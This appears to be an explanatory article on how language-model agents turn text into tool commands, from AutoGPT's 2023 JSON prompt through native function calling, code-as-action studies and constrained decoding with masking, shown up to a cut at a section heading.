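# Structured commands and tool plugins in autonomous agents built on language models

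## How a model's text becomes an action

An autonomous agent built on a language model is a program that works towards a goal over many steps, with the model's output determining each step. People use such agents to search the web, edit files, write and run code, and operate other software. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. An ordinary program around the model, which engineers call the harness, reads the model's output, picks out the parts formatted as instructions, and carries them out. AutoGPT, an open-source agent that video game company founder Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, brought this arrangement to a wide public.

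A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. The model is trained to predict how a text continues. To generate text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, the software running it picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier steps and the reply in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a maximum of one million tokens for several 2026 models and warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. AutoGPT's instructions put the limit at 4,000 words.

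A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can request, such as a web search or a file write. The harness gives the model a tool definition for each, stating its name, purpose and arguments. A command is structured text, written by the model, that names a tool and fills in its arguments; vendors also use the terms "tool call" and "function call". According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives only the definition and, later, any result the harness sends back, never the tool's code.

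### The agent cycle

The harness and the model take turns in a loop that has changed little since 2023. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the version inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most others follow the same order:

1. The harness builds the input from standing instructions, tool definitions, the user's request and, from the second round on, the record of everything so far.
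2. The model generates a reply, token by token.
3. The harness parses the reply. That is, it looks for a command and separates the tool's name from the arguments.
4. It checks the command: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments fit, whether this agent may run it.
5. It runs the function.
6. It appends the command and its result to the record.
7. It goes back to the first step with the longer input.

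The loop ends when the model writes a reply with no command in it, which the harness passes to the user as the answer. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which a user asks for failing software tests to be fixed. In the first round the model issues a command to run the tests, and three fail. In the second it issues commands to read the source file and the test file. In the third it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth reply is plain text reporting the fix, so the harness stops. A developer can also limit the number of rounds or the spending. A two-round limit would have ended this session before the edit. Anthropic's software sets neither limit by default.

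The model retains no information between rounds. The harness has to resend the record of earlier steps, such as the first test run, so the input grows with each round. Bolin notes that an agent may issue hundreds of commands for one request and use up its context window, at which point Codex replaces the long record with a shorter one.

### One cycle of AutoGPT, spring 2023

AutoGPT ran this loop on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, general-purpose models with no special channel for commands. Everything depended on a long prompt. A developer posting as stevenic published it in April 2023 in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, after a night of running it through GPT-4 by hand and repairing bugs on the way. The prompt gave the model a role ("Story-GPT"), a goal (a short story about flowers), some constraints and a numbered list of 20 commands:

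| No. | Commands, with their arguments | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | `google` (input); `browse_website` (url, question) | the web |
| 3–6 | `start_agent` (name, task, prompt); `message_agent` (key, message); `list_agents`; `delete_agent` (key) | handing work to further copies of a model |
| 7 | `clone_repository` (repository_url, clone_path) | copying a code project |
| 8–12 | `write_to_file` (file, text); `read_file` (file); `append_to_file` (file, text); `delete_file` (file); `search_files` (directory) | files |
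| 13–16 | `evaluate_code` (code); `improve_code` (suggestions, code); `write_tests` (code, focus); `execute_python_file` (file) | code |
| 17–18 | `generate_image` (prompt); `send_tweet` (text) | pictures and posts |
| 19–20 | `do_nothing`; `task_complete` (reason) | waiting and shutting down |

The list varied between versions. *AutoGPT's Prompt*, a capture timestamped 18 April 2023, has 19 commands. It adds `execute_shell`, which ran commands on the user's machine, and lacks `send_tweet`, although one of the prompt's goals was to grow a Twitter account.

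After the commands came the required form of the reply. The model had to answer in JSON, a plain-text notation in which braces enclose named fields and their values. One field held "thoughts", the other the command. The first reply in the forum thread looked like this, with the longer passages cut:

```json
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need to write a short story about flowers.",
    "reasoning": "...",
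    "plan": "- Research different types of flowers ...",
    "criticism": "...",
    "speak": "..."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": {"input": "types of flowers and their meanings"}
  }
}
```

AutoGPT's main loop parsed this text, repairing malformed JSON where it could, and asked the user to approve the command unless the user had switched to continuous mode. It then looked up `google` among its functions and ran the search with the given input. The loop added the result to the message history as an ordinary sentence beginning "Command google returned:". In the forum session, the result was a list of rose colours and their meanings, such as white for purity and yellow for jealousy. The next input ended with a fixed line asking the model to determine the next command and use the format above. According to a comment in AutoGPT's code, this line came last because the history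 between the format instructions and the line could distract the model from choosing a command.

The second reply was a correctly formed `start_agent` command that set up a helper to think of story ideas. But its instructions to the helper left out the flower meanings that the search had just returned, so stevenic had to add a new argument to pass them to the helper.

The "thoughts" fields gave the model a plan to work from when it wrote the command, since a model generates each token from all the text before it. The harness also saved the whole reply, so the thoughts became input to later steps, as *AutoGPT's Prompt* points out. In the rose example, the model repeated its plan almost word for word from one reply to the next. Of the five fields, "speak" was a summary for the user, and "criticism" was supposed to catch mistakes. Based on that one night, stevenic reported trouble after removing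 "reasoning" and doubted that "criticism" was necessary. Nobody in the thread ran a controlled comparison.

### Why the prompt guaranteed nothing

The prompt instructed the model to use only the listed commands, to respond only in JSON, and to make sure the reply could be read by `json.loads`, the Python function that turns JSON text into data. These instructions were only input text. They made a well-formed reply more likely, but nothing in the system prevented the model from producing a malformed one. In the forum's copy, the prompt's template had a comma after the last field in two places, so a model that copied it exactly would have produced a reply that `json.loads` rejects.

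Stevenic found that the models, especially GPT-3.5, sometimes added or dropped a closing brace, left out the command, or invented commands and arguments that were not on the list. Sending the error message back to the model usually produced a correct reply, and with such repairs the developer reached about 100 model calls in a row without a failure.

Users complained more about what AutoGPT did with well-formed commands. It often got stuck repeating the same subtask. Developers blamed its poor record of what it had already done, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the small context window. AutoGPT also presented invented facts as true, and errors compounded because each step built on the output of the last. Runs were expensive too. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per thousand tokens of input and 6 cents per thousand of output, so a step that sent 4,000 tokens and received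 500 cost about 15 cents, and a hundred such steps cost 15 dollars even if they accomplished nothing. These reports date from the spring of 2023, and several generations of models have since replaced the ones they describe. They are therefore weak evidence of how often agents fail in late 2026, though harness builders still limit rounds and spending for the same reasons.

### Where the pieces came from

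AutoGPT combined ideas that researchers had already tried separately. In OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a version of GPT-3 answered questions by operating a text-only web browser with a short list of commands, including "Search" with a query, "Quote" with a passage to save as a reference, and "End: Answer". The harness ignored any other text but counted it towards the maximum number of actions. The researchers wrote that a model trained only on ordinary text could not use the browser because it would not know the format of valid commands, so they collected around 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. AutoGPT skipped that step and relied on GPT-4 to follow a written description of its commands.

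The alternation of thought and command comes from ReAct, a way of prompting a model. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a Google model, PaLM-540B, write a thought, then an action such as `search[entity]`, then read the observation that came back. A thought only adds to the text from which the model generates its next action. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, the method answered 27.4% correctly, against 25.7% for actions without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without searches. Gains were much larger in a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, where ReAct beat models trained specifically for the task by 34 and 10 percentage points. The paper also reported that the model sometimes repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop, a fault that AutoGPT's users later rediscovered.

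Researchers dispute whether the thoughts caused ReAct's gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the results in the household game to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task. Changes as small as swapping in synonyms made the method perform worse. If this explanation is right, ReAct's results are little evidence that AutoGPT's "thoughts" helped, because AutoGPT's prompt contained a template but no worked examples.

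Toolformer, from Meta, put the commands inside running text. In one example the model writes that 400 out of 1,400 participants passed a test, opens a bracket, writes a call to a calculator, and then an arrow. At the arrow the software interrupts generation, runs the calculator, inserts 0.29, and lets the model finish the sentence with "29%". Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, needed only a handful of human-written examples per tool. They let a model scatter possible calls through a large body of text, ran them all, and kept those that made the following words easier to predict. In symbols, they kept a call if

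L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the next few tokens when it has the call and its result, L⁻ is the smaller of the errors with no call and with the call but no result, and τ is a threshold. They then trained the model on the text with the surviving calls in it. In their tests Toolformer could make at most one call per input, a limit they set so that it would not call tools endlessly, and so it was not yet an agent in AutoGPT's sense.

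### From requested JSON to trained commands

On 13 June 2023, eleven weeks after AutoGPT's release, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with extra training to detect when a request needs a function and to reply with JSON that fits the function's description. Developers could now send a list of tool definitions with the request and get the command back in a separate part of the response, instead of inventing a reply format and asking for it in the prompt. Willison, in a blog note of the same day, *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*, described the feature as in effect the ReAct pattern with models trained to carry it out.

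Training made correct commands more likely but did not guarantee them. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (August 2024) reported that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored below 40% on the company's own test of following complicated formats, and that developers had been relying on prompting and repeated attempts.

### Reading a tool definition

The descriptions that developers send are written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for specifying which fields a piece of JSON must have and what values they may hold. The example below rewrites AutoGPT's `write_to_file` in the format that OpenAI's current guide, *Function calling*, prescribes. A third argument lets the function also do the work of `append_to_file`.

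```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "write_to_file",
  "description": "Save text to a file in the project folder.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "file": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "File name, e.g. story.txt"
      },
      "text": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The text to save"
      },
      "mode": {
        "type": "string",
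        "enum": ["overwrite", "append"],
        "description": "Replace the file or add to its end"
      }
    },
    "required": ["file", "text", "mode"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The first line marks the entry as a function. The model must write the `name` to call the tool, and the harness looks up that name to run it. The `description` is prose for the model. Together, the name and description provide most of the information the model has for choosing among tools.

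The JSON Schema is the part inside `parameters`. `"type": "object"` means that the arguments must be a set of named fields in braces. `properties` lists these fields and gives each one a type. All three here are strings (pieces of text); other types include numbers, true-or-false values and lists. An `enum` lists the only allowed values, so `mode` can only be "overwrite" or "append". The fields listed under `required` must all be present, and `"additionalProperties": false` forbids any that the definition does not name. The last line, `strict`, is part of OpenAI's interface, not JSON Schema. It tells OpenAI's servers to constrain the model's output to the schema during generation. Without it, the output may not match the schema.

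AutoGPT's version of the same tool was a single line: `8. Write to file: "write_to_file", args: "file": "<file>", "text": "<text>"`. It named the arguments but did not specify their types or what would happen to an existing file. The fuller form takes up more of the context window, because OpenAI inserts the definitions into the model's instructions, and the customer pays for them as input.

A command that fits this definition carries arguments such as `{"file": "story.txt", "text": "The end.", "mode": "append"}`. If `text` is missing, the mode is "prepend", or there is an extra field called `folder`, the arguments don't satisfy the schema, and a harness can detect this without judging what the user wanted. No schema can catch a command that is valid but wrong. For example, if the user asked for one more line at the end of a finished story and the model wrote "overwrite" instead of "append",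 the arguments would still satisfy the schema, and the harness would replace the story with "The end."

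## Choosing the form in which the model writes its commands

A tool definition fixes the arguments of a command but leaves open what text the model should write to issue it. In late 2026 agent builders use six forms. Here each of them adds "The end." to a story:

| Form | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| JSON requested in the prompt | `{"command": {"name": "write_to_file", "args": {"file": "story.txt", "text": "The end.", "mode": "append"}}}` |
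| Native function calling | a header naming the tool, then `{"file": "story.txt", "text": "The end.", "mode": "append"}`, set off by special markers |
| Tagged text | `<write_to_file><file>story.txt</file><text>The end.</text><mode>append</mode></write_to_file>` |
| Free text | the tool's name, then raw text such as a patch (a list of changed lines) containing `+The end.` |
| A program that calls tools | `write_to_file("story.txt", "The end.", "append")` |
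| A shell command | `echo "The end." >> story.txt` |

The forms overlap. A program or shell command usually reaches the harness as an argument of a native function call, and many models write JSON between tags. The form affects how many tokens a task takes and how often the model makes mistakes, and it limits what the harness can check before running anything.

AutoGPT's method of asking for JSON in the prompt still works with any model that follows instructions reasonably well. Lagent, an open-source library, includes a version of the agent called *autogpt* that cuts the format instructions down to a demand for strict JSON and a type declaration listing AutoGPT's fields. Its documentation gives a default limit of two attempts to get a reply that the software can parse. Prompts can also ask for formats other than JSON. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) had the model choose tools in a separate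 step, using ordinary language, and reported 87.5% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for structured calls.

### What happens underneath native function calling

*Notation Matters* (2026) reports that most providers have adopted the function-calling convention OpenAI introduced in June 2023. Developers send and receive JSON, but the model reads and writes a single stream of tokens, so the provider's software translates in both directions. OpenAI discloses only that function definitions reach its closed models in a syntax they were trained on. Its open-weight gpt-oss models use a published format called Harmony, and OpenAI's guide to Harmony shows the whole translation process.

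It starts with a chat template, a fixed pattern that turns messages and tool definitions into one text. Harmony's template rewrites each JSON Schema as a type declaration in the style of the programming language TypeScript. The earlier definition of `write_to_file` becomes:

```ts
// Save text to a file in the project folder.
type write_to_file = (_: {
// File name, e.g. story.txt
file: string,
// The text to save
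text: string,
// Replace the file or add to its end
mode: "overwrite" | "append",
}) => any;
```

The template puts such declarations in a developer message, adds the user's request, and ends with the start of a reply for the model to continue. Special markers separate the parts. Each is a single token with its own number in the model's vocabulary: 200006 opens a message, 200008 divides its header from its content, and 200012 ends a command.

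OpenAI's example has a user asking about the weather in San Francisco and a tool named `get_current_weather`. The model first writes a short note that it needs this function, in a channel reserved for reasoning. Then it opens a new message whose header names the tool as recipient and gives the data type as JSON. The content is `{"location":"San Francisco"}`, followed by the marker that ends a command. At that marker the software stops generating, parses the message and passes the developer an object like this one:

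```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_123",
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "arguments": "{\"location\":\"San Francisco\"}"
}
```

The harness runs the function and returns the result under the same `call_id`. The template turns the result into a message from the tool and opens another reply. It also keeps the model's reasoning note in the input, since the model may continue that reasoning once it has the weather. OpenAI advises developers to drop such notes after the model gives a final answer.

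OpenAI warns that gpt-oss does not work correctly in any other format, because the models learned these markers in training. To guarantee valid arguments, the software also has to block illegal tokens during generation.

Other open-weight models mark their commands with readable tags. In an example from *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model writes an ordinary sentence, then an opening tag containing `function=` and the tool's name, then JSON arguments and a closing tag. The serving software scans the output for the opening tag and treats what follows as a command. The tags differ between model families, so anyone running an open model has to match the parser to the model.

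A model can also learn several formats. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training on nine combinations, with tool definitions in JSON, XML or Markdown and commands in JSON or two kinds of XML. The developers chose Markdown definitions for everyday use because they took 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON. Their first compact templates dropped or distorted parts of some definitions, a bug that would look to a user like a slightly weaker model. Fixing it raised accuracy from 74.65% to 76.98% on BFCL, a benchmark that checks whether models call the right functions with the right arguments.

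### Several commands in one reply

With native function calling, one reply can contain several commands, and OpenAI advises developers to assume it will when they write their harness. The `call_id` ties each result to its command. Commands issued together have to be independent, because the model writes all of them before it receives any result. The model can look up the weather in five cities this way, but it can't find the largest file and delete it, because the second command depends on the result of the first. The harness may run the commands all at once or one after another, which matters if two of them write to the same file. A developer who wants no batches can set `parallel_tool_calls` to false, which limits the model to at most one command per reply.

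Some models also drop commands from very long batches. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 for up to 100 independent JSON commands in one reply. It issued the full set every time when asked for up to 70, three times out of four when asked for 72, and never when asked for 100. GPT-5.6-Sol issued all 100. When Claude wrote a program instead, it made all 100 calls, because a loop needs only a few lines regardless of the number of items.

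### Code and patches inside a JSON string

JSON is awkward when an argument is itself a program. Take these two lines of Python, which save two file names:

```python
with open("largest.txt", "w") as f:
    f.write("march.pdf\njune.pdf\n")
```

As an argument in JSON they become:

```json
{"code": "with open(\"largest.txt\", \"w\") as f:\n    f.write(\"march.pdf\\njune.pdf\\n\")"}
```

A JSON string may not contain a raw line break, and it ends at the first unescaped quotation mark. So every quotation mark in the program gets a backslash, the line break becomes `\n`, and each `\n` already in the program gets a second backslash. The model has to produce all this token by token without confusing the two kinds of `\n`. If it writes `\\n` for the line break after the colon, the JSON still parses and the argument is still a string, as the schema requires, but Python reads a backslash and an "n"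 where the line should end and rejects the program.

Patel and colleagues saw this symptom in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, which wrote literal `\n` sequences in multi-line scripts even though the prompt explicitly asked for real line breaks. The smaller GPT-5-nano handled the same prompt correctly, so the researchers attributed the problem to the three models' abilities rather than to the instructions.

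Free-text tools avoid the problem. OpenAI calls them custom tools. The developer declares a name and a description, and the model can send any string, such as a Python program exactly as it would appear in a file. The developer can also attach a grammar that the text must follow. Without a grammar, the harness receives a single string and has no separate fields to check.

A more structured command can still be the better choice for editing existing code. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave coding agents edit commands that act on a program's structure instead of raw text. Edit errors per task fell by 76–88% for capable models, although two of the models tested used more tokens.

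### One task in three forms

Suppose a folder called `reports` holds twenty files and no subfolders, and the user wants the names of the three largest saved in a file. The agent has `list_files`, which returns the names in a folder, `file_size`, which returns the size of one file in bytes, and `write_to_file`. In JSON commands the job looks like this, with nineteen near-identical lines left out:

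```text
{"name": "list_files", "arguments": {"directory": "reports"}}
{"name": "file_size", "arguments": {"file": "reports/march.pdf"}}
...
{"name": "write_to_file", "arguments": {"file": "largest.txt", "text": "reports/march.pdf\nreports/june.pdf\nreports/may.pdf", "mode": "overwrite"}}
```

A program that calls the same tools as functions needs three lines:

```python
names = list_files("reports")
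names.sort(key=file_size, reverse=True)
write_to_file("largest.txt", "\n".join(names[:3]), "overwrite")
```

And a shell command needs one, without any of the three tools:

```bash
ls -S reports/* | head -n 3 > largest.txt
```

| Form | Model turns | Tokens of commands written | Tokens of earlier commands and results reread |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, one command per turn | 23 | 430 | 7,600 |
| JSON, sizes requested in parallel | 4 | 430 | 1,250 |
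| Program | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Shell command | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The turns include the final message to the user. The token counts are rough estimates at 3.5 characters per token. They leave out the standing instructions and tool definitions, which the harness also resends on every turn.

The JSON version takes at least four turns with these tools, because the model needs the names before it can request the sizes, and the sizes before it can choose. It then has to find the three largest by reading twenty numbers. In the program, `names` holds the list, `sort` calls `file_size` for each entry, and `names[:3]` keeps the top three, so the file sizes never enter the context window.

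Part of the gap comes from the tools rather than the form. If `list_files` returned both names and sizes, the JSON version would need only three turns and about 60 tokens of commands. OpenAI's guide recommends merging functions that always run in sequence. But a developer can merge functions only for needs known in advance, whereas a model can write a new combination for each request.

The savings grow with larger amounts of data. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding which of 20 employees overspent their travel budget. Direct commands would bring more than 2,000 expense items into the context window, while a program adds them up outside it and returns two or three names. Anthropic measured a drop in average token use from 43,588 to 27,297 on complex research tasks.

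### CodeAct and the comparisons that followed

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this form, which they call CodeAct, on 17 models. Each action is a piece of Python code. An interpreter runs it and returns the output or the error message, which the model can use to correct its code. The model can also import existing Python packages, so not every ability needs a separate tool. The researchers expected models to do well with CodeAct because the models' training data contains a lot of code and very little of any particular JSON command format.

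Two tests compared commands written as code with commands written as JSON. Each task in the first test needed only one call, so loops and variables could not help, and code did about as well as JSON or better for most models. The second test used 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools, with at most ten turns each. Code raised success on these tasks by up to 20 percentage points and needed up to 30% fewer actions. The strongest model, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, did better with JSON on single calls, at 82.7% against 76.7% with code. But on the multi-tool tasks it solved 74.4% with code and 52.4% with JSON, and code took 5.5 turns on average instead of 7.6.

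Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, for 12 of the 17 models. But for two of those 12, all three formats tied, in one case with a success rate of zero, and for four others, code led the next format by only two tasks out of 82. The large gains of the stronger models are better evidence for code than this count.

Several studies from 2026 repeat the comparison on newer models. Patel and colleagues, at PwC, tested 14 of them on 309 BFCL tasks. Programs matched or beat JSON commands for 11 models, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points. The average over all 14 fell slightly, from 78.6% with JSON to 77.0% with programs, because of the three models with the line-break fault. Without those three, it rises from 78.0% to 82.3%. The functions in this test only returned their own arguments, so the study could measure whether models wrote correct calls as code, but not the benefit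 of filtering real results. On chains of dependent calls, code did better than JSON for six models and worse for seven.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, used working mock services, such as billing and a calendar, and checked what state each agent left them in. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting outside tools.) Programs used 70–90% fewer tokens than JSON commands in the main comparison. However, the JSON agents had all 42 tool definitions in their input while the others searched for the tools they needed, so the form of the commands explains only part of the saving. A fairer pair of set-ups gave both kinds of agent the same small preselected set of tools, with JSON as a fallback for the programs:

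| Model | Success with JSON | Success with programs | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.4% | 98.3% | 62% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 86.6% | 93.3% | 62% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.3% | 67.2% | 72% |

The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. After allowing for that, Rai found a statistically significant gain only for Qwen, on a score combining success, tokens and time.

Rai's other result, which is more useful in practice, concerns descriptions of what tools return. A program depends on the format of this output, but an ordinary tool definition describes only the input. When Rai removed the descriptions of return values, the success rate with programs fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron, in both cases below the rate with plain JSON commands. Qwen lost less than two points. The three-line program above would fail in the same way if `file_size`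 returned `{"bytes": 482113}` instead of a bare number, because Python cannot sort such objects. OpenAI's interface has an optional `output_schema` field for describing return values.

For coding agents, the form of the commands seems to affect cost more than pass rates. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex in three set-ups: their usual tools, the shell plus tools for reading and searching files, and a single tool that runs Python or shell code. The tasks were 93 computing problems and 100 software repairs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Pass rates stayed within three percentage points of each other. Compared with the cheaper of the other two set-ups, the single code tool cut costs by 24.6% for Claude on computing problems and by 19.9% for Codex on repairs. For Claude on repairs it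 cost 14.4% more, though this difference could be due to chance, and the model wrote 40% more output tokens. The researchers think this is partly because it had to write each edit as a Python script.

Giving models only a shell has become a serious option as they have improved. Yang and colleagues report that an agent called SWE-agent once gained 10.7 points on SWE-bench by giving models special file and editing commands instead of a plain shell. Its successor, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines long and uses only the shell, yet it has scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset. None of these comparisons covers GPT-6, which OpenAI's current guide uses in its examples.

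### What a harness can no longer check

When a model sends `write_to_file` with a file name and the mode "overwrite", the harness can apply a simple rule, such as asking the user before replacing an existing file. The shell command above also replaces `largest.txt` if it exists, but the only sign of this is a `>` inside a string. Even reading a program in advance may not show what it will do, because if it writes to `names[0]`, nobody knows which file that is until the program runs. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found that programs save tokens and time, but they warn that limits schemas once enforced now depend on code the model has generated.

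OpenAI and Anthropic both keep part of the protection that structured commands provide when the model writes code instead. In OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes JavaScript that runs in an isolated environment with no network connection and no general access to files, so it can affect the outside world only through the developer's tools. Each time the program calls one of these tools, it pauses and the harness receives an ordinary command with a name and arguments, which it can check or refuse. Anthropic's version works similarly in Python. A shell command doesn't pause for such checks once it has started.

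Writing commands as a program still loses some of the protection. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* states that tools with strict schema enforcement do not work from inside a program. A program can also fail halfway, after some of its calls have already changed something. OpenAI therefore advises developers to make functions safe to repeat, and to use direct commands by default for writes and anything that needs approval.

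### Which form suits which job

Native function calling is the sensible default for an agent with a modest number of tools and short arguments, particularly if its commands send, delete or pay for something. Each command arrives by name, and the model has trained on the format. JSON requested in the prompt makes sense mainly for models without such training. Tagged text suits people who serve open-weight models themselves, and they should use the tags the model learned. If the text between the tags is raw rather than JSON, the model also doesn't have to escape special characters. Free text suits a tool that takes one argument, a long piece of code or a patch.

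Having the model write a program is worthwhile when a task involves many similar calls, or large results that code can cut down. In Anthropic's internal tests, programs reduced billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. In the same tests, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8% on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent makes one or two calls at a time. The instructions for writing programs use tokens too, so programs save tokens only above a certain number of calls, which Patel and colleagues put at about 26 parallel calls in their set-up. Programs help little when the model has to read each result before choosing the next step, for instance when it judges whether a web page answers a question.

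The shell suits coding agents, which already work with files and command-line programs, provided they run somewhere they can do little damage. An agent can also combine forms. It might use a program to collect and compare inventory figures, then issue a direct command to place an order, subject to the user's approval.

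## Enforcing the format while the model writes

To guarantee a command's format, the software that runs the model has to at each step block every token that would break the format. Engineers call this constrained decoding, and OpenAI's `strict` setting turns it on for a tool.

### Masking illegal tokens

Before the model starts writing, the software compiles the tool's JSON Schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are legal. It then turns the grammar into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving from one to the next as characters arrive. The current state records how far the output has got, for example "inside the value of `mode`". Generation then repeats five steps:

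1. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software finds the tokens that can come next and still leave a legal output possible.
3. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity. Engineers call this masking.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A score of minus infinity becomes a probability of zero.
5. The software samples a token, and the automaton advances by that token's characters.

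The loop ends when the model produces its end-of-output token, which the mask allows only once the output is complete.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula for the masked distribution. In slightly simplified notation, let h be everything the model has before it at step t, including the tokens it has already written, and let s be a candidate for the next token. Then

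P′(s | h) = P(s | h) / Zₜ if s is legal, and 0 if it is not

Zₜ = Σ P(s′ | h), summed over all legal tokens s′

Zₜ is the share of the model's probability that falls on legal tokens. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

The `mode` field of `write_to_file` allows only "overwrite" and "append". Suppose each word is a single token and the model, having just opened the string for this field, gives "overwrite" a probability of 0.5, "append" 0.3 and "prepend" 0.2. "Prepend" is illegal, so Zₜ is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. After masking, the probability of "overwrite" is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and that of "append" is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. If the user wanted the text at the start of the file, the mask has replaced an invalid command with a valid one that puts the text in the wrong place or erases the existing contents.

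### Why masking changes the odds

The mask tests only whether a legal ending exists. It takes no account of how likely the model was to reach one.

Suppose the grammar allows an output to start with token A or token B, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After A, only 10% of the model's probability is on legal continuations, while after B all of it is. Masking doesn't affect the first choice, because both tokens are legal, so the output starts with A 90% of the time. After A, masking removes the illegal continuations and scales up the probabilities of the legal ones so that they add up to 1.

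Now suppose the software let the model write freely and threw away every illegal output. Of 100 attempts, 90 would start with a, and 9 of those would be legal. The other 10 would start with b, and all would be legal. That leaves 19 outputs, of which 9 start with a, or about 47%. This is what conditioning on a legal whole means:

P(a | legal) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47

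*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correct probability of a next token is proportional to P(s | h) × c, where c is the chance that the model, writing freely after that token, would finish with a legal output. In the example, c is 0.1 for a and 1 for b. Masking in effect sets c to 1 whenever any legal ending exists, however improbable. Computing c exactly is not feasible because it requires adding up the model's probabilities over every possible continuation.

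The researchers also showed the effect on a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints. Then they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because the model generated 0 as its first digit about half the time, and from there 00000 was the only legal output.

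How much masking distorts the output depends on how often the mask intervenes. Nguyen and colleagues show that masking divides the probability of a whole legal output by the product of the Zₜ along its path. If the model would have written only legal tokens anyway, every Zₜ is 1 and masking changes nothing. The distortion should therefore be small for a model trained on its provider's own command format, but it may be large when the format is unfamiliar. Researchers also dispute whether masking makes the commands themselves less accurate, and have tested this in separate experiments.

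### Methods that correct the odds

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards illegal outputs. It is exact but impractically slow when legal outputs are rare. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) speeds it up by recording dead ends and avoiding them in later attempts. ASAp, the method of Park and colleagues, starts from ordinary masking. After each output, it records how much probability led to illegal strings and uses this to lower its estimates of c. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) starts from a legal output and repeatedly regenerates parts of it. All of these methods require running the model repeatedly.

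Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, compared ASAp with plain masking on 14 small grammars for logical formulas, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With a limit of 100 samples per grammar, ASAp ended up further from the exact distribution than masking on 11 of the 14, and it took 16.6 seconds per output instead of 3.0. Their own method, SHIM, does the heavy computation once per grammar, collecting 1,000 unconstrained completions and training a small model to predict c from the automaton's state and the candidate token. SHIM's distribution was four to five times closer to the exact one than masking's, and it ran nearly as fast. On four database queries, the version of SHIM that needs less computation did better than masking on three and worse on one.

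A provider can also train the model to suit a grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and reports an average gain of 9.8 points over ordinary masking on three tasks, with no extra computation when the model is in use.

The benefit looks modest for tool calls. Dang, Song and colleagues tested 1,000 function-calling requests on Llama-3.1-8B in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026). Their software kept 16 partial drafts at once, used a small statistical model to estimate c, copied the promising drafts and dropped the rest. Accuracy with JSON was 71.5%, compared with 69.7% for 16 drafts with plain masking, and each token took about three times as long.

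The same study found an improvement that takes less computation. With ordinary masking, a model can keep opening legal braces until it reaches the token limit, which leaves the output incomplete. With a limit of 128 tokens, this happened to nearly 5% of the masked JSON outputs. Blocking every token that would leave too little room for a legal ending reduced the figure to zero. Generation was 10% slower than with no constraints, compared with 8% slower for ordinary masking. As far as Dang and colleagues know, OpenAI's interface and the open-source engines XGrammar and Outlines lack this check.

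### Tokens that cross grammar boundaries

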